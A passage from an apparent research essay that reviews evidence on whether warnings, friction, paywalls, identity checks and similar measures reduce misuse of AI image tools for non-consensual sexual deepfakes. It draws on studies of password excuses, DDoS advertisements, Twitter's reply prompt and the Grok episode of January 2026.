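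The second story is the least convincing rebuttal. Zoe suffers because Doug talks about the videos when he is drunk, so a user could conclude that Doug's mistake was talking. The toolkit adds that a British man went to prison for making deepfake abuse images of children for his own use, but that is a different crime from Doug's. It also says that most people think it is wrong to make videos like Doug's, especially of people they know. That is closer to the real objection, but the toolkit reports this opinion without arguing for it.

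John Twomey and his colleagues tested the course in three preregistered studies with 1,628 people in total. Some tests involved groups with high rates of perpetration. *Deepfake/Real Harms* reports that participants became less likely to believe myths such as "it isn't real, so it isn't harmful". Their intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes fell only partly. The effect on intentions to watch them was still present at follow-ups between one week and one month later.

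The fall in belief may have been smaller than it looks. The toolkit's questionnaire includes the statement that deepfakes aren't harmful if they are just jokes. Someone who has just read a rebuttal of that statement knows which answer the researchers want. This is less of a problem weeks later, when people have had time to forget the wording.

The lasting effect may have been on watching because of the roles the stories give the user. The user doesn't make the fake in any of the three stories. In two of them the user "likes" it, and in one the user also passes it on. Someone who has only watched such videos may recognize themselves in these stories more easily than someone who makes them. Another possibility is that few participants intended to create any, which would leave little room for that intention to fall. For an image tool, however, creation matters most.

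The university's publicity claims more than the study showed. The press release for the course is titled *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), but the researchers measured people's beliefs and intentions, not whether they engaged with such images. The project's website describes *Deepfake/Real Harms* as "proven to reduce intentions", giving creating and sharing as examples. This description is more accurate, but it omits the qualifier "partly".

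University College Cork also says it plans to try the course with secondary school students, so there are no results yet for the age group that shares fakes of classmates. In the doctoral thesis *Socially (de)constructing deepfakes*, Twomey (2025) calls for research aimed at different kinds of perpetrators.

### Excuses for breaking password rules

In *Don't make excuses!*, Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2013) studied three excuses for breaking password rules at work: that it harms nobody, that there is no alternative, and that a good employee has earned some leeway. Messages that answered these excuses lowered people's stated intention to break the rules about as much as messages about punishment did.

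The same team later compared three messages in *Don't Even Think About It!* (Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues, 2018). One explained why a security rule mattered, another said that other employees would follow it, and the third answered an excuse for breaking it. Answering the excuse strongly reduced intentions to break the rule, explaining the rule reduced them weakly, and mentioning other employees had no effect. When the scenario suggested an excuse, only the message that answered excuses reduced those intentions.

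That last result is the best evidence that the content of the rebuttal matters, because if any reminder of the rule were enough, the other messages should have helped too. But the researchers knew which excuse the scenario suggested and could prepare an answer to it. The designers of an image tool don't know which excuse a user has in mind, so the tool may rebut "it's only a joke" when the user thinks the woman deserves it.

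Siponen and colleagues tried a longer intervention with employees at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates. Many staff knew a password policy existed but couldn't remember what it said, and they based their passwords on things like a child's name. They thought strong passwords were too hard to remember.

In a 90-minute session, one of the researchers taught staff about strong passwords and had them discuss the traits of their own passwords in small groups. The researcher also explained to 66 of the employees why each of eight common excuses didn't justify a weak password. Another 21 attended a session without that part. The employees who heard the rebuttals became less inclined to use the excuses and more inclined to use strong passwords, and both changes were still present three weeks later.

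The employees chose sessions to suit their schedules, so the two groups may have differed from the start, although a questionnaire given beforehand found no significant differences. The results also rely on what employees reported, since nobody checked their passwords afterwards.

The researchers doubted that making people feel guilty would be enough. They tried to create cognitive dissonance between employees' habits and what they now knew, and gave them a way to resolve it. Everyone learned memory tricks for strong passwords. It had been partly true that strong passwords take too long to create, but the training changed that, and the instructor told the first group that the tricks removed this excuse.

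An AI company could do something similar for a student who says they have no time to write an essay, by offering to help with an outline. It can't offer a similar alternative to someone who wants a nude picture of a colleague, because no version of that picture is acceptable without her consent, so a notice can at most give the user an easy way to stop.

Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, found that people used excuses even when breaking a rule could end their careers, but that messages about certain and severe punishment still made them less inclined to break it. A company can therefore use these warnings together with messages that answer the excuse.

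### Advertisements for would-be attackers

Police campaigns against denial-of-service attacks provide some evidence about behaviour. These attacks flood a website or game server with traffic so that other people can't use it. Illegal services called booters sell them for as little as $10 a month, often to young gamers. Police forces have bought Google ads that appear when people search for booters.

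Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime*, tested four advertisements in the Netherlands over 14 weeks. Google rotated the ads but didn't assign them at random, so the study was a quasi-experiment.

| Approach | Headline | Share of showings that led to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
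| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

The social advertisement was the closest to an anti-neutralization message. Below the headline was a question about whether readers wanted their friends to be unable to play because of a prank. This wording included both the excuse that it is a prank and the people that excuse overlooks. The advertisement got about 23% more clicks per showing than the legal warning. The reorienting advertisement, which suggested training for gaming competitions, did worst. Its text also called readers losers, so the result may not count against offering people an alternative.

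People who clicked didn't necessarily change their minds, though. About 85% of visitors left the linked page immediately, and the rest stayed for an average of 17 or 18 seconds. For every 1,000 times Google showed an advertisement, there were about 62 clicks and only about nine visits that didn't end immediately.

In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) later examined whether ad campaigns affected the attacks themselves. They evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries, including the one that had tested the four advertisements, using a difference-in-differences comparison with similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks rose by 29.6% during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese one.

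The campaign with the four advertisements was one of the five. The best estimate is that attacks rose by about 6%, but the published standard error gives a 95% range of roughly a 24% fall to a 46% rise. So the campaign didn't measurably reduce attacks, even though it included the advertisement that got the most clicks, but the study could have missed a useful reduction.

The study could have missed an effect partly because it grouped attacks by the victim's country, while Google showed the advertisements by the searcher's location. In data from one booter, 48.1% of attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. If that is typical, advertisements that prevented a tenth of those domestic attacks would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 5%, far too little to detect. The campaigns also mixed several kinds of advertisement, so even a clear fall in attacks wouldn't have shown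 that answering an excuse caused it.

The most encouraging result comes from an earlier British campaign that mostly didn't try to answer excuses. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency ran Google ads telling young people who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that these attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on the UK stayed level until August, then jumped and began to grow again.

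Collier and colleagues believe the advertisements caused the change. But as Moneva and Leukfeldt point out, the NCA was also visiting potential offenders at home, and a visit from the police is much harder to ignore than an advertisement. A British court had also sentenced a 19-year-old over a well-known booter on 19 December 2017, just before the campaign began. Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks on the UK fell by 20% after that sentencing, but only for about three weeks, so the sentencing can't by itself explain why the number of attacks stayed flat for six months.

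If the advertisements did help, it may be because they told people that these attacks are illegal. Moneva and colleagues say that many people who start experimenting with the attacks don't know they are breaking the law. The NCA's message could have removed the excuse that attacks were allowed, made punishment seem more likely, or both. We can't conclude from this that an appeal about harm would have worked as well. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British campaign may have worked better than theirs because it used more legal warnings.

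### When messages backfire

A message that forbids something makes some people want to do it more. Psychologists call this reactance and explain it as resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. Much of the evidence comes from campaigns against film and television piracy.

Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024), in *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages explained by Gender and Attitudes*, asked 962 British adults how often they watched pirated films and television. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read one of three real campaign messages or none, and asked how often they would watch pirated content in future. The table shows the change between the two answers.

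| Message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat offenders will lose network access and may face legal action | −52% | +18% |
| Pirate sites expose users to viruses and fraud | −23% | +31% |
| Creators deserve payment for their work | +15% | +16% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant for both threats, and men who already approved of piracy reacted worst. This is a concern for legal warnings in image tools, since most people who use such tools to abuse others may be men.

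The increases among men are less certain than they look. If the four groups were of similar size, each had about 90 men, of whom only about 35 had watched anything pirated in a typical week, so a few high answers could change the percentage a lot. The figures also measure intentions. The University of Portsmouth's *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences* (2024) says that men increased their piracy "behaviours" by 18%, but the researchers did not observe what anyone did afterwards.

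Studies of actual behaviour have found different results. In the GetFit trials, which targeted men, legal warnings reduced attempts to enter the fake sites. Whitman and colleagues also describe research on a French law that could cut off repeat offenders' internet access. Public awareness of the law was associated with a rise of 22% to 25% in French iTunes sales, compared with sales in similar countries. Men may dislike a threat enough to defy it in a questionnaire but still avoid the risk in practice.

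The piracy results are weak evidence that answering an excuse backfires, because the messages that provoked men were threats. The message about creators came closest to answering the excuse that piracy harms nobody, and had no significant effect. The 15% rise among women doesn't suggest reactance, because women who read no message also planned to pirate more than before.

The message about creators may have failed partly because few people held the excuse it was meant to answer. Only 15% of men and 10% of women agreed that piracy does no significant harm to individual creators. This can't be the whole explanation, because the message also had no detectable effect on people with more favourable attitudes to piracy. The message was about industries and the economy and didn't describe anyone who had lost money, so readers could accept all of it without picturing a victim.

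Earlier piracy studies reviewed by Whitman and colleagues found conflicting results. De Corte and Van Kenhove found in 2017 that a campaign about harm to artists reduced intentions to pirate, while a legal campaign did not reduce them overall and even raised them in a "cavalier" group. Levin and colleagues had found threats more effective than appeals to conscience. Differences in wording probably explain some of this conflict, which is a reason to test each message on the users who will see it.

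Tone may also matter. One person who completed the deepfake course said it felt "more like a pause button" and didn't seem preachy. University College Cork published this feedback and presumably chose a favourable comment, but the course does ask people to work out the harm for themselves, which should feel less like an order.

Another worry is that a notice naming an excuse could teach it to a curious user who had never thought "it's only a joke." Grolleau and Meunier argued in 2022 that anti-piracy campaigns contain too many arguments and make piracy seem normal. By the same reasoning, a notice that lists five excuses for making sexual deepfakes might suggest that many people make them.

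Barlow and colleagues provide a partial reply. Their message worked even when the scenario had just suggested an excuse, so a rebuttal can apparently still help once someone has the excuse in mind. But because the scenario supplied the excuse, the study can't show how many people would have picked it up from a rebuttal.

The simplest precaution is to state the fact without mentioning the excuse. "The woman in this picture is real" counters the belief that a fake is harmless, without suggesting that excuse to users who hadn't thought of it. It may be less effective for users who don't see the connection. A company could test this by showing some users both the excuse and the fact, showing others only the fact, and comparing how many in each group continue with the request.

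### Beliefs, intentions and acts

The evidence that these messages change beliefs is fairly good. Both the deepfake course and the password training weakened people's excuses, and in the password study the change lasted at least three weeks. But both took far longer than anyone would spend reading a notice, and nobody appears to have tested a ten-second version shown at the moment of upload.

The evidence that these messages change intentions is mixed. It is strongest for workplace rules, where the excuses are mild and breaking the rule brings little pleasure. For sexual deepfakes the improvement was partial, and for piracy the closest equivalent had no measurable effect.

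Very little evidence shows whether these messages change what people do. The European advertisements didn't consistently reduce attacks, and the British campaign that may have done so relied mainly on the law. These studies were too imprecise to show that answering excuses fails, but they don't support claiming that it works. A designer could reasonably add one true sentence about harm to a legal notice, because doing so takes almost no effort, but shouldn't count on it to prevent many requests.

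## Friction: pauses, confirmations, limits and paywalls

A message, such as a line of text beside the upload button, can counter an excuse only if the user reads it. Friction can stop even people who read nothing. It might make them wait through a ten-second countdown on a blank page, pay, or choose between two buttons before they continue. A full-screen warning, like those in the GetFit trials, combines friction with a message.

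Small obstacles should most affect people who only slightly want the harmful output. Suppose a curious user would spend at most one minute getting a fake nude of a colleague, an opportunistic user ten minutes, and a committed user a whole weekend. A two-minute wait would put off the curious user. Setting up a paid account might take 15 minutes, which would put off the opportunistic user too. The committed user would accept either obstacle or look for another tool.

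A delay can also last longer than the mood behind a request. A man who wants a humiliating picture of his former girlfriend an hour after an argument may not want it the next morning. But a company can't impose long delays on everyone. If one photo edit in 1,000 is abusive, a ten-second wait on every edit takes up nearly three hours of other users' time for each abusive request it delays. Friction therefore makes most sense when a tool applies it only to risky requests.

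### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

Twitter tested a prompt that paused users before they sent an offensive reply. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico describe the six-week randomized experiment, which they ran with 219,052 users while working for the company. An algorithm flagged offensive replies in English, and human raters judged 95% of a sample of the flagged replies to be toxic. When users in the treatment group tried to send a flagged reply, Twitter showed them the text again, asked whether they wanted to review it, and let them send, edit or delete it. The control group saw no prompt.

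| What users did after a prompt | Share of prompted replies |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69% |
| Revised it | 22% |
| Cancelled it | 9% |

Revising a reply didn't always make it milder. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than before, 60 were equally offensive and 3 were more offensive. Some users had only replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks. If the sample is typical, about 8% of prompted replies became milder and another 9% disappeared.

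Over the six weeks, the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, or 5.80 per user instead of 6.20. Most offensive replies didn't trigger a prompt, so the effect is smaller than the 17% of prompted replies that improved. Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and the average user got about two in total. Judging by the published counts, the prompted replies probably account for about three quarters of the drop, and replies people never wrote account for the rest.

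That later effect was largest among frequent offenders. The treatment group had 12.9% fewer users who wrote at least five replies that qualified for a prompt, according to the study's table. Its discussion section gives the drop as 20%, which doesn't match the counts. Other people's answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% versus 3.1%).

The experiment can't show whether the pause itself caused any of this, because no group saw a neutral pause. Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state" and expected it to prevent tweets that users would later regret and delete, but the two groups deleted about the same number of tweets. The prompt may instead have worked by telling users that Twitter considered the reply offensive, or that Twitter was checking what they wrote.

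One result suggests that friction can work on repeat offenders as well as casual users. People who got a single prompt during the experiment and people who got five or more were equally likely to cancel the first one (11%). Someone who insults strangers every week may do it out of habit and be easy to interrupt. An AI company shouldn't assume that a user with several past violations is committed to breaking the rules, at least when the violations are minor.

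A rude reply is also easier to give up than most things people ask an image tool for. The writer can remove an insult and still make the point, and users in the treatment group sent about as many replies in total as the control group. A man who wants a nude picture of a colleague has no milder version to fall back on, so the share of replies that users cancelled is a better guide to how he would respond to friction than the share they cancelled or softened, though still a rough one.

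### Full-page warnings and habituation

In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) compared different wordings of a full-page warning about disinformation. They had 238 people look up four facts on a simulated search engine. In two of the searches, a warning appeared the first time a participant clicked on a useful result. Participants visited another source in 86% of the searches with a warning and 19% of those without one.

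Some of the eight warnings explained what disinformation is, while the bluntest showed a skull and said only that the website was dangerous. Among liberal participants, 87% visited another source after the warning they understood best and 85% after the one they understood least. Results for conservatives were similar, and more frightening designs didn't work measurably better than mild ones.

Kaiser and colleagues suspect that friction caused much of the warnings' effect, though they didn't test this. Their comparison of the best- and least-understood warnings was also too small to rule out a moderate difference. The skull warning may have worked by frightening people and the longer warnings by helping them understand the risk, in which case the words mattered in both.

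Friction easily diverts people when something just as good is one click away, and the participants had other results that answered the same question. Somebody who wants an image of one particular person should be harder to divert, unless another tool will make it. So we can't use the 86% to predict how many users would abandon a request, but it is a reason to take seriously the possibility that they would switch to another tool.

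In an earlier laboratory study, Kaiser and colleagues compared full-page warnings with a small notice beside the search result. Students clicked past the small notice in 33 of 40 cases and past the full page in 18 of 40. Thirteen of the 20 students who got the small notice said they hadn't been aware of a disinformation warning. Users could also miss a line about consent beside an upload button, however well a company words it. Ahmia's redesign also suggested that layout matters about as much as wording.

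Interruptions may stop working once people are used to them. On Twitter, the same users became more likely to send their reply unchanged with each new prompt. They may have stopped noticing the prompt, or they may have learned that ignoring it had no consequences. A company could test this by changing the prompt's design, which should help only if users had stopped noticing it.

Some warnings still work despite habituation. Kaiser and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, which kept users away from malware and phishing sites roughly 75% to 90% of the time. But the danger was to the users themselves, as in Silic and Black's experiment.

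### Consent boxes, upload checks and rate limits

Before editing a photo, an image tool could ask the user to confirm that the person in it has consented. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten undressing sites. Some displayed a pop-up forbidding photos of people who hadn't consented, but none asked users at upload whether the person had consented, and none checked whether they had.

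A consent box can stop a careless user. Someone who wants to put a friend in a silly costume may not have thought to ask the friend, and the box gives them a reason to. It can also stop people who would rather not lie directly. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated less when they had to spell out the dishonest instruction than when they could set a vague goal.

Ticking a box is much easier than spelling out a lie, because the company has already written the false statement. The box may even give the user an excuse. A student who ticks it to make a picture of a classmate can think that the site allows such pictures and that he has done what it asked. If the box says "I have the right to use this photo", he might reason that this is true because he took the photo himself, and so think about copyright instead of his classmate.

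Better wording would remove some of these excuses. The tool could show the question "Has the person in this photo agreed to this edit?", make "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose, and stop if the user chooses "no". It could also have the user type who the person is and how they agreed, so a liar would have to invent these details. An honest user could answer in a few words. A randomized trial could compare the box, the typed answer and a ten-second wait by counting how many users abandon the edit and how many try again later.

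A company also shouldn't treat a user's answer about consent as proof. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, bans content that depicts people without their explicit consent. But in *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 200 models there for generating images of identifiable people, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Asking about consent, like showing a warning, is more useful for ordinary edits that could embarrass someone than for sexual ones, which a tool should refuse.

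Upload checks examine the photo itself instead of relying on what the user says about it. Offlimits tested the undressing sites with AI-generated pictures, including some of children who looked about 14 and 6. A few sites refused these pictures, but most turned them into nudes. A working age check would therefore block some of the worst requests, but it wouldn't help an adult whose photo somebody else uploads.

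Rate limits restrict how many images each user can make in a given period. They can slow down someone producing images for sale or working through photos of a whole class, unless that person can easily open more accounts. They don't stop a student who wants one picture of one classmate.

Undressing sites already use limits and delays to make money. Bernard reports that 26 of the 29 apps in his summary of Kaylee Williams's research had a free trial or free tier, and around two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. One site that Offlimits tested queued a free request behind 125 others and offered a shorter wait to anyone who bought credits. This kind of friction does least to slow the people who most want the image, because users impatient enough to pay get through faster.

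### What happened when Grok started charging

In January 2026, the social network X put a paywall on a tool that people were using for abuse on a huge scale. Users had been replying to women's photos and asking Grok's public account to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The table combines two sources. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the number of images before the paywall. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) gives the share that showed people in minimal clothing and the share that came from verified users.

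| Period | Access to image editing through Grok's account on X | What the counts showed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 30 December | Free, with daily limits | 311,762 images |
| 31 December to 8 January | Free, with daily limits | More than 4.4 million images; around half of a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed minimal clothing |
| From 8 or 9 January | Paying subscribers only | Fewer images, but no published total; under 10% showed minimal clothing by 13 to 14 January |
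| From 14 or 15 January | Paying subscribers only, with a ban on putting real people in revealing clothing | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made leotards and one-piece swimsuits |

The number of images rose about fourteenfold after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. His post probably made people aware of the feature and made using it look like a joke. The tool was already free, so lower friction can't explain the jump. Despite the daily limits, at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualized pictures of women, by the Times's conservative estimate.

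A threat of punishment hadn't stopped people from making sexualized images with Grok either. On 3 January, Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Grok had generated about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over a 24-hour period. But Musk made the threat in a post that many users may never have seen, so it is a poor test of whether a warning at the moment of the request would work.

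The paywall probably reduced the number of images a lot, but we can only guess by how much. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues say only that the number fell "significantly".

The paywall is less likely to explain the change in what the images showed. If paying and non-paying users had asked for similar things, charging would have reduced the number of images but left the share showing minimal clothing at around half. That share fell to under 10%, which suggests that X had added filters by 13 or 14 January, around the time it announced the ban on revealing edits. The two measures overlapped, so their effects on sexualized images can't be separated.

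In the same two weeks, French authorities and Britain's communications regulator opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and some users may have got bored with the joke. No comparable group of users kept free access to the X account, so this was a much weaker natural experiment than the comparison of countries in Google's study.

The paywall also had gaps. TechSpot (2026), a technology news site, added "update: not paywalled" to the headline of its report. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the separate Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Anyone the paywall stopped on X could use the app instead, but there are no counts of how many did.

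Moving to the app might still have reduced some of the harm. Grok's account on X posted each image publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post, while an image in the app stays private unless the user shares it. That may spare the woman public humiliation, though she still hasn't consented to the picture. The content of private images can also be worse. AI Forensics described the images from Grok's own site as far more explicit than those on X.

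A paywall does little to stop people who already pay. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose photos users had turned into sexual images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, and called X's restriction of Grok's image tools to paying users ineffective. Charging for a feature can also suggest that using it is acceptable, much as a ticked consent box can. Paywalls require payment details, as Figueiredo (2026) points out in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, so any drop in misuse may partly reflect the loss of anonymity.

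### Whether people go elsewhere

Research on crime prevention suggests that friction won't send every user to another tool for the same image, which is the usual objection to it. Criminologists have heard a similar objection to locks and street lighting, and have generally found that displacement is partial. Some offenders move or change their methods, but many don't, because finding another opportunity, such as a car without a steering lock, takes effort.

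People can find another tool online with very little effort. Offlimits found no apps in the Apple and Google stores made specifically for digitally undressing people, but a simple Google search led to pages that listed and promoted websites for doing so. Less obvious tools had stayed in the stores. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, describes a test in which 109 of 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores could make a sexual deepfake.

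People can also download a model and run it themselves. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on the sharing site Civitai that users had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Some were of people with small followings, including one Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. A new model of someone could take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes to make.

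One person can download many models, and the makers advertised only some of them for sexual use, so the 15 million downloads don't show how many people have made sexual deepfakes. They also don't show how many images were made, since a single download can produce any number. The student with a photo of a classmate won't find a ready-made model of her. To train one, he would need enough photos and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which most laptops don't have. An undressing site is a more realistic option for him.

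Committed users look for tools they can control. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of 4chan, found that models, prompts and other tools for making images independently accounted for 75% of requests for resources. Mainstream products still mattered, with Grok making up 12.9% of mentions of specific models. Stronger safeguards on Grok would inconvenience some of these users, but most of what they asked for would remain available.

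The history of deepfake communities gives more reason for doubt. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, when it had over 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* recounts. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

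Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B. They estimated how much activity to expect in each deepfake section from trends in the same site's other pornography sections, a method called synthetic control. Activity then rose above that estimate in several places:

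| Site and section | Extra posts per week | Lowest possible p-value? |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Yes (0.100) |
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | Yes (0.037) |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | Yes (0.020) |
| Site B, fakes | 17 | No (0.535) |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | No (0.167) |

The p-values come from repeating the analysis as if the law and the closure had affected each of the other sections instead. A section gets the lowest possible p-value if its change stands out more than the changes in all the others. 4chan had only nine usable comparisons, so its p-value couldn't go below 0.1, however large the increase. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

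Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Their results make it unlikely that the two events reduced activity overall, but migration probably can't explain the whole increase. An earlier count found 48,734 posts in MrDeepfakes' whole history, or fewer than 200 a week, and Site A alone gained several times that many a week. Site A's increase also began before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April. Better image tools may have raised activity everywhere, which trends in ordinary pornography wouldn't capture.

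Closing a forum is also different from slowing down a casual user, because people who post in deepfake forums already know where else to go or can find out from other members. Someone who tries an image tool out of curiosity has no such network and less reason to keep looking.

The Grok episode offers some indirect evidence about these casual users. Free undressing sites existed long before December 2025, but a feature built into a social network attracted far more requests. According to TechSpot, the other top websites for such content averaged 79 similar images an hour between them, against Grok's 6,700. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out images that people make privately on undressing sites, and because many of Grok's images showed bikinis rather than nudity. It still suggests that many people who wouldn't seek out an undressing tool will use one on a site they already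 visit.

Friction therefore seems likely to move some curious and opportunistic users to other tools, and nearly all committed ones. Suppose friction stops 30 of 100 users on a mainstream tool, and 10 of those 30 go to an undressing site. Overall, 20 users stop, but the 10 who moved may get more explicit images from a site with weaker checks. If 25 of the 30 moved, only 5 would stop, and the harm might increase.

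When a company adds friction to its image tool, search engines and app stores can influence how many users move to another one. The friction will probably prevent more abuse if an undressing site is no longer the first alternative that frustrated users find.

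## Identity cues: being known and seeing oneself

A user who would sit through a ten-second wait might still stop when he sees his own name beside the upload button. The reason might be accountability, if he worries that the company could ban or report him. Or it might be self-image, if the name reminds him that he thinks of himself as a decent person and is about to make a nude picture of a classmate. Self-image could stop him even if nobody would ever find out.

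The same cue can make people feel accountable to others and remind them of how they see themselves. Accountability, like a legal threat, can restrain someone who feels no guilt, while a reminder about self-image works only on someone who would feel guilty. Most evidence on accountability comes from comment sections, and most evidence on self-image comes from cheating games.

### South Korea's real-name law

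In July 2007 South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. Sites could still display nicknames, so other readers didn't learn who had written a comment, but the authorities could find out. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) compared posts on two forums in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. One forum used nicknames, and the other, run by a newspaper, had always displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 insulting expressions, and did the same for a similar period in 2006, when the law hadn't changed.

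| Forum | Posts containing | Before and after the law, 2007 | Same period, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | Swear words | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Nicknames | Insulting expressions | 31.2% → 22.7% | 29.2% → 33.5% |
| Real names | Swear words | 4.7% → 4.7% | 6.9% → 5.2% |
| Real names | Insulting expressions | 18.9% → 17.7% | 21.6% → 17.8% |

Swearing and insults fell on the nickname forum, although they had risen there the year before. The law made no visible difference on the other forum, where everyone could already see who was posting.

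Much of this modest improvement may have come from a change in who was posting. Of 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in 2006. People who had posted before the law were also less likely to post again than in 2006 (31% against 37%). An AI company could see a similar improvement if its abusive users moved to another tool.

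The average for these 199 people also combines opposite results. Those who posted only once a month became less likely to swear again, while those who posted more than ten times became more likely to. This fits the idea that identity cues mostly influence casual offenders, although the groups were small.

Most large Korean sites had already verified their users at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything when the law took effect. If the law changed their behaviour, it probably did so by making them aware that they were identifiable. This is mildly encouraging for an AI company, which could give signed-in users the same reminder in one line.

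Poynter (2012) reported that the Korean regulator's own study found the policy had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%. South Korea dropped the policy soon after the study. If the regulator meant percentage points, its result is not far from the 1.5-point fall in swearing that Cho and Kim found.

Naver, the country's leading web portal, later tried to make commenters answerable to other readers by showing everyone their past comments. According to *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, people then posted fewer malicious comments, but also fewer comments of every other kind.

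### Pictures of watching eyes

Some psychologists have suggested that seeing a picture of eyes makes people behave better because they feel watched. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 216 results from 91 articles and found a small average effect, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.26 in studies that counted how many people did something. If 20 of 100 users would abandon a request anyway, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 24.

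Even that may be optimistic, since researchers have increasingly failed to reproduce the effect. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, defends some of the original work, including his own. He accepts that the effect is fragile in economic games, but argues that failures there don't refute field studies in quite different conditions. That is a fair point about replication, but Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between types of experiment or behaviour, which gives little reason to expect a much larger effect in everyday settings.

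Showing people a picture of eyes, which can't report anyone, tests whether a vague feeling of being watched is enough to change behaviour. The feeling seems to have barely any effect. An AI company can make a stronger claim that users are being watched, because it often knows which account made a request.

### What AI companies know and do

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asks some users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the check may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or as part of a safety review. The user shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy due to take effect in July 2026 extends these checks to a small group of users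 whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, so that they can appeal.

OpenAI's age check reveals less about users. Since January 2026, the company has estimated from users' behaviour whether they are under 18, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). Adults misclassified as minors can correct the error with an ID and a live selfie, but OpenAI learns only that they are adults. Such a check doesn't necessarily make users feel that the company knows their name.

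The strictest checks apply to the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security specialists more capable models than the public gets. Individual members must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access.

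OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag suspicious activity and trained staff review it in context. If a user has broken the rules, OpenAI may ban them, close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people. The company counted more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

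Users may learn more from individual cases than from these policies, because few people read policies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic had told police about a chat in which a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home. But a reader might reasonably conclude from that story that companies report people who threaten shootings, and not students who make fake nudes.

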